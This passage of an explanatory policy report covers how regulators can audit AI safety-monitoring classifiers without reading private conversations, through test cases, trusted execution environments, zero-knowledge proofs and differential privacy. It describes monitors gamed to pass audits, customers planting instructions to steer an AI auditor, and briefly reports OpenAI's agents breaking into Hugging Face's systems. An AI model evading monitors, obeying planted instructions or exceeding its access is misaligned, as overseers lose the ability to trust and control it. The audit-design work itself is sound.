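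A fairer contract would divide responsibility according to what each side controls. The provider would pay for restrictions caused by faulty software or an unannounced threshold change. The customer would be liable for lost records, ignored alerts and false reports, and for failing to tell end users that the system had flagged them. Neither could use the contract to avoid a claim from a victim who never signed it. If a laboratory dismissed a genuine flag and someone used its work to hurt people, a court would have to examine both the laboratory's investigation and the provider's decision to rely on it.

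## How a regulator can audit monitoring without reading the content

An adjudicator can decide whether one flag against the virology laboratory was right. A regulator needs to know how the monitor treats all customers, including those who never appeal, but the provider has no readable conversations to hand over. The regulator, or an auditor working for it, has to find out three things:

- Is the declared system the one running? Attestation and a public release log can identify the software.
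- Does it judge accurately, and as accurately for virologists as for novelists? To measure this, the auditor needs examples whose correct answers somebody knows.
- Does the provider act on the output as it says it does? Account records can show this, and they contain no conversations.

A provider could install the right software but run it on only part of its traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which concerns agreements between countries, treats this as a major obstacle for a classifier whose inputs stay secret. It suggests keeping the AI model's weights inside the data centre and closely monitoring every chip there. A domestic regulator could start with an easier check, comparing the number of requests the provider billed with the number the monitor processed. The regulator would also need the software itself, which companies often withhold.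 Anthropic, for example, has described a design for confidential computing but published neither its source code nor its binaries, according to *OpenPcc*.

### Sending known cases through the live system

An auditor can test a monitor without exposing anyone's private conversations. The auditor collects messages, some known to be harmless and others known to be dangerous, sends them through ordinary accounts, and records which ones the monitor flags.

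Suppose the monitor flags none of *n* harmless cases. Its false-positive rate, *f*, may still be above zero, because *n* cases in a row pass without a mistake with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The auditor therefore looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, an auditor who finds no errors in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 harmless cases with no wrong flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. With one wrong flag among 300 cases, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

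A limit of 1% is of little use for a large service, since it would allow 10,000 wrong flags among a million innocent accounts. The auditor can judge whether a limit is tight enough by combining it with a number the provider already has, the share of all accounts that the monitor flags. Call that share *q*, and the upper limit from the tests *f*ₘₐₓ. Then:

precision ≥ 1 − *f*ₘₐₓ / *q*

The hypothetical provider from earlier flagged 1,099 of its million accounts, or 0.11%. If tests had shown a false-positive rate below 0.01%, at least 91% of those flags would have been correct. The detector's actual false-positive rate was 0.1%, so a test on 30,000 harmless cases would have produced about 30 wrong flags, enough to show that the rate was too high. The flag rate and the false-positive rate must use the same unit, either accounts or conversations.

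An overall test can miss a badly treated group. In the same example, virology laboratories made up 500 of the million accounts, so a proportional sample of 30,000 cases would include only about 15 from virologists. If the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of those, virologists would account for only three of the roughly 30 mistakes, and the auditor could easily overlook the pattern. A separate test of 20 virology cases would be much more revealing, because at that error rate there is only about a 1% chance that all 20 would pass.

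A regulator may be able to measure how differently a classifier treats two groups without seeing inside it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who had to estimate this difference. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. However, these were simple programs with artificial data, and a monitor that reads long conversations may be harder to measure.

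### Why test cases can mislead

The rule of three assumes the test cases are a random sample of real use, and invented cases are not. A virologist asked to write a typical question will probably write a tidy one. Real conversations may run to forty messages, with pasted laboratory notes and half-finished sentences. Adding more tidy questions makes the estimate more precise but no more representative of real use.

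*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a monitor's errors on real traffic that no human may read. A second model receives the input and the monitor's decision, and estimates whether the decision was correct. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, tried this on three openly available safety filters and 13 public datasets. In the most successful version, they tested GPT-5.4 on one dataset after showing it ten labelled examples from other datasets.

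The weakest filter made the right decision 58% of the time. The second model correctly judged 84% of that filter's decisions and found 72% of its mistakes. About a quarter of the decisions it marked as mistakes were actually correct. The second model did less well with a better filter, Qwen3Guard. The most accurate version improved on accepting all of that filter's decisions in only 6 of the 13 datasets. When the second model received only a scrambled fingerprint of each text, the average gain fell to three percentage points or less. Faulkner and colleagues also found that different second models shared some failures. A regulator could use these estimates to choose which flags to investigate first, but they are too unreliable to publish as an error rate.

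A provider could also make its monitor behave better during a test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. A monitor could detect an auditor by their payment card, network address or style of question. The auditor can make this harder by buying access through ordinary companies and spreading the cases over many accounts and several months.

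In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different input instead of the real one. In this case, access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive. A regulator that wants to measure errors may manage with ordinary accounts, but one that suspects deception needs legal or technical access to the system.

### Running the tests inside a trusted execution environment

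Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to test a model when its developer and the auditor do not trust each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a testing program and a set of test cases.
2. A trusted execution environment (TEE) starts up and attests to its software. The auditor sends in the encrypted tests, and the developer sends in the encrypted model. Neither can see what the other has sent.
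3. The TEE runs the tests and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When people use the model later, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

In monitoring, the last step would let the laboratory confirm that the auditor had tested the same classifier that flagged it. The provider could not swap in a more lenient version for the audit. It also could not train the classifier on the test cases, because it would never see them. But a classifier might still treat artificial-looking questions differently from real ones.

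Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Their TEE had no graphics processor and limited memory, so they had to compress the model. It processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expected graphics processors with built-in protection to cut the extra cost to about five times. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an auditor who tests a compressed classifier cannot assume that the full version makes the same mistakes.

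Producing the test cases would be harder than running them, even at the slow speed. Running 30,000 cases of 100 tokens each would cost about $174 and occupy one machine for 19 days. If an expert needed five minutes to confirm that each case was harmless, checking them all would take 2,500 hours.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more cautious about the largest models and expects that evaluating them confidentially will require significant gains in efficiency. Many monitoring classifiers are much smaller than the models they monitor, but to audit Anthropic's check in which Claude assesses its own conversations, an auditor would have to run Claude itself.

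A TEE could also let an auditor examine real flags. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside a TEE, where it can search private files and answer an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 answers can reveal at most 80 bits, about as much as ten typed characters. A regulator could choose 40 flags at random and ask whether each exchange sought help in making a pathogen more dangerous. It would learn roughly how often the monitor was right and almost nothing about anyone's research.

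Rowstron tested the system on the program code of 21 computer science papers, not on conversations. The prototype sends some of the material to an outside company's model for analysis, which a bank would probably forbid. A smaller model could run entirely inside the TEE but would reason less well. The owner of the files can also plant instructions in them to influence the AI auditor. The system does not prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of what the auditor read, so investigators could discover the planted instructions later. In a monitoring audit, a guilty customer would have written the text and would have a motive to plant instructions in it.

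*RouteScan* (2026) describes an audit that uses records of hardware activity instead of the text. Some large models send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts, which leaves a pattern in the hardware's activity. The regulator uses labelled test requests to learn which patterns accompany harmful requests, then looks for those patterns in the provider's records. This might reveal misuse that the monitor missed. But the provider collects the records, so the regulator would need some assurance that they were complete. A suspicious hardware pattern also explains even less than a category and a severity, and would be poor evidence against any particular customer.

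### Conversations that customers volunteer

Customers can read their own conversations and may choose to show them to an auditor, but those who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. Of the hypothetical provider's 1,099 flagged accounts, 1,000 were innocent and 99 guilty. If a fifth of the innocent customers and 2% of the guilty ones volunteered, the auditor would see about 200 wrong flags and two correct ones. It would conclude that 99% of flags were wrong, when the true figure was 91%.

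Laboratories that do secret research may also refuse, for the same reason they avoid appeals, so the auditor might hear mostly from customers whose vocabulary rarely causes the classifier to make errors.

It is better for the auditor to draw flags at random and ask those customers for permission to check them, because it then knows how many refused. Suppose it picks 100 flags, 60 customers agree, and 48 of their flags turn out to be wrong. The share of wrong flags in the sample is then between 48%, if all 40 unchecked flags were right, and 88%, if they were all wrong. That range is wide, but it accounts for what the auditor could not see. Offering an AI reader inside a TEE might persuade some of the reluctant customers and narrow the range.

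### Proving that the provider followed its own rule

Legal disputes often create the same problem as these audits, because proving a claim can require revealing a secret. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of regulators who must disclose their algorithms, which can make those algorithms easy to evade. A *zero-knowledge proof* can help because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

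A toy example uses remainders after division by 23. The provider has a secret number, 7, and has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. It can prove that it knows the secret as follows:

1. The provider picks a random number, 4, and sends the regulator the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The regulator replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The provider calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.
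4. The regulator checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

The reply does not reveal the secret 7, because the regulator does not know the random 4 used to compute it. A provider without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. Anyone could find the 7 by trying every number, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

More elaborate proofs can cover a whole calculation. The provider publishes a commitment to its classifier's weights and threshold. For a particular flag, it then proves that this classifier scored the conversation above that threshold. The regulator sees neither the conversation nor the weights.

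Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed proofs of this kind for official decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The proofs were meant to establish *procedural regularity*, which a 2016 summary of the article defines as announcing a rule in advance and applying it consistently to every case. A provider that secretly lowered its threshold for one disliked customer would fail this test, but one that flagged every virologist under a consistent but foolish rule would pass. Kroll and colleagues treat regularity as a basis for further investigation, for example into discrimination, not as a substitute for it.

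Rowstron points out that zero-knowledge proofs work well for precise mathematical statements but poorly for questions of meaning. A proof can show that a score was above 0.80, but it cannot show whether an exchange concerned legitimate vaccine research, because no formula defines that.

The other limitation is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of a model's calculations as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was already slow. Computing directly on encrypted text is also slow. *OpenPcc* cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second this way, or one word every several seconds. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes how an outside service could check an AI agent's planned actions without seeing the text or holding a decryption key, provided the approximations involved are small enough to leave the decisions unchanged.

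A provider could save most of the expense by making a cryptographic commitment to every decision but proving only those the auditor later picks. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the provider broke its rule in fewer than 1% of cases. Someone has to keep the conversations until the auditor chooses, so if they are stored for 30 days, the auditor would have to choose at least every 30 days.

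### Verifying a secret list of images

Systems that compare private photographs with a list of known child abuse images need a different check. The public cannot see the list, because publishing it would help offenders, so people cannot tell whether someone has added other images, such as a political cartoon. Critics raised this fear about Apple's abandoned plan to scan iCloud photos.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) offers three partial answers. Several outside groups can certify the list, with a proof that enough of them approved it. The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list without revealing the list's contents. It can also guarantee that people whose photographs matched by mistake will eventually learn of the match, which gives them a chance to complain.

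These proofs do not establish that every item on the list is illegal. The outside groups may be careless, and the public can ask only about images it thinks of. A campaigner could check a famous protest photograph but would not know to check one that a government had quietly added last week.

The proof about lawful images could be adapted to AI monitoring, even though a classifier doesn't work from a list. A society of virologists could publish several hundred ordinary research questions, and the provider could prove after each update that none of them triggers a flag. But the provider could train its classifier not to flag those particular questions, so the society would have to keep changing them.

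### Following a flag to the restriction

To check whether a provider acts as it says it does, the auditor needs the signed findings that left the monitor and the record of what happened to each account. The auditor can then look for permanent bans that followed a "low severity" flag, notices that never went out and appeals that waited for months.

The weakness of auditing account records is that the provider writes them. European platforms already submit their reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that the platforms control what they report and how they describe it, so they can misclassify decisions or omit them. It proposes software that analyzes the platforms' content directly and reconstructs the missing reports.

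Outsiders cannot reconstruct reports about private conversations in this way, but customers have their own copies of the notices. A regulator could ask a random sample of customers for these and check that each restriction appears in the provider's records. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a more formal version for secret surveillance orders in the United States, in which judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they did and prove that their accounts are consistent without revealing the cases. If the provider, the customer and the adjudicator each did this, a missing restriction would show up as a mismatch.

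The auditor's own dangerous test cases should also get some of its accounts restricted. It can then check whether the notice arrives, file an appeal and time the reply.

Account records also limit how accurate a provider can claim to be. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, shows how a platform's existing records can constrain its stated precision without any sample of content. If every reversal corrects a mistake, for instance, there were at least as many errors as reversals. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, so on that assumption at most 99.6% of them were right. The limit is generous, but a company that advertised 99.9% would contradict its own records. The limit fails if reviewers were wrong to reverse the bans, or if many of the reversed bans came from an earlier period. The paper is theoretical and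 does not test the method on real data.

### Publishing counts without exposing customers

Regulators and the public may want to know how many virology laboratories a provider flagged, but even a total can reveal who was flagged. If one laboratory knows that 39 of its rivals were flagged and the provider publishes a count of 40, that laboratory may be able to work out the fortieth.

*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to the count. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon):

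Pr(result with the laboratory) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without it)

If ε is 0.5, any published figure is at most 1.65 times as likely with the laboratory in the data as without it, and vice versa, so the competitor learns very little from the figure. The usual method adds random noise to the true count, and the result is within 6 of that count 95% of the time. A provider that had flagged 40 laboratories would typically publish a number between 34 and 46.

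The noise hardly affects the main finding. In the invented example, the monitor wrongly flagged 100 of 500 virology laboratories. With noise, the reported rate would be between about 19% and 21%, which is still alarming. For a speciality with only five laboratories, however, the noise would obscure the result.

Repeated reports weaken the protection, because an observer can average out the noise. If the provider published a fresh count for the same laboratories every month for a year, the limit of 1.65 would rise to about 400, so an annual report would be safer. The provider could also lie about the original count and blame the noise for any discrepancy, so an attested program should do the counting. The surveillance design in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* also lets several organisations calculate a joint total without showing each other their own figures. Competing AI companies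 could use the same technique to publish an industry-wide rate.

### What regulators can demand

Most of these methods need the provider's cooperation, and some companies will not volunteer it. The law gives European authorities considerable powers to insist.

| Power | Whom it covers | What it could produce without the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 37: independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense | Very large platforms and search engines | Test results, account records and answers from staff |
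| DSA, Article 40: access to data | The same companies | An explanation of the classifier's design, logic and testing; data for approved researchers |
| DSA, Article 69: inspection by the European Commission | The same companies | Entry to offices, copies of records, explanations of algorithms and data handling |
| DSA, Article 72: monitoring by the Commission | The same companies | Access to databases and algorithms, orders to keep documents, help from outside experts |
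| GDPR, Article 58: investigation by a data protection authority | Any company handling personal data covered by the GDPR | Information, data protection audits, access to premises and equipment |
| White House accord: external auditor | Six companies that signed voluntarily | Whatever the company agrees to provide |

The DSA powers in the table apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would not help a laboratory that uses an API. None of them expressly requires a company to keep conversations or hold a key to them. Under Article 40, a company that has no access to data requested by approved researchers may ask the authority to change the request, but it must suggest an alternative. An attested test or a noisy count would be a reasonable one. The Commission could ask for more under Article 72, for example by having its experts run test cases on the classifier.

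Data protection authorities have a wider reach and can get conversations from organizations other than the provider. If a hospital holds the chatbot conversations that OpenAI cannot read, the authority can order the hospital to produce them. EU countries may limit this power over people bound by professional secrecy, which could protect a law firm's files. The GDPR also requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies. A provider that is the controller for its own monitoring therefore cannot answer every question by saying that its staff have no access. If it cannot show that the monitoring is lawful, the authority can restrict or ban the monitoring.

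In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Microsoft, which runs its own monitoring on Azure, is not a signatory.

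The six have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have set no date for the auditors to finish. The accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and biological weapons. An auditor might therefore check whether the monitor catches attackers, but has no clear mandate to check how many innocent customers it locks out.

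OpenAI's recent arrangements suggest how much access a voluntary auditor can expect. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the accord. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. AI safety researchers made the same criticism to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

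One of the four, the non-profit research group Transluce, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are useful, but Transluce's assignment does not include wrongly restricted accounts.

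An earlier investigation was narrower still. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An auditor of account restrictions who accepted similar terms could be barred from examining the error rate at all. The companies could prevent this by requiring a false-positive test for each major customer group in the standards due on 31 January.
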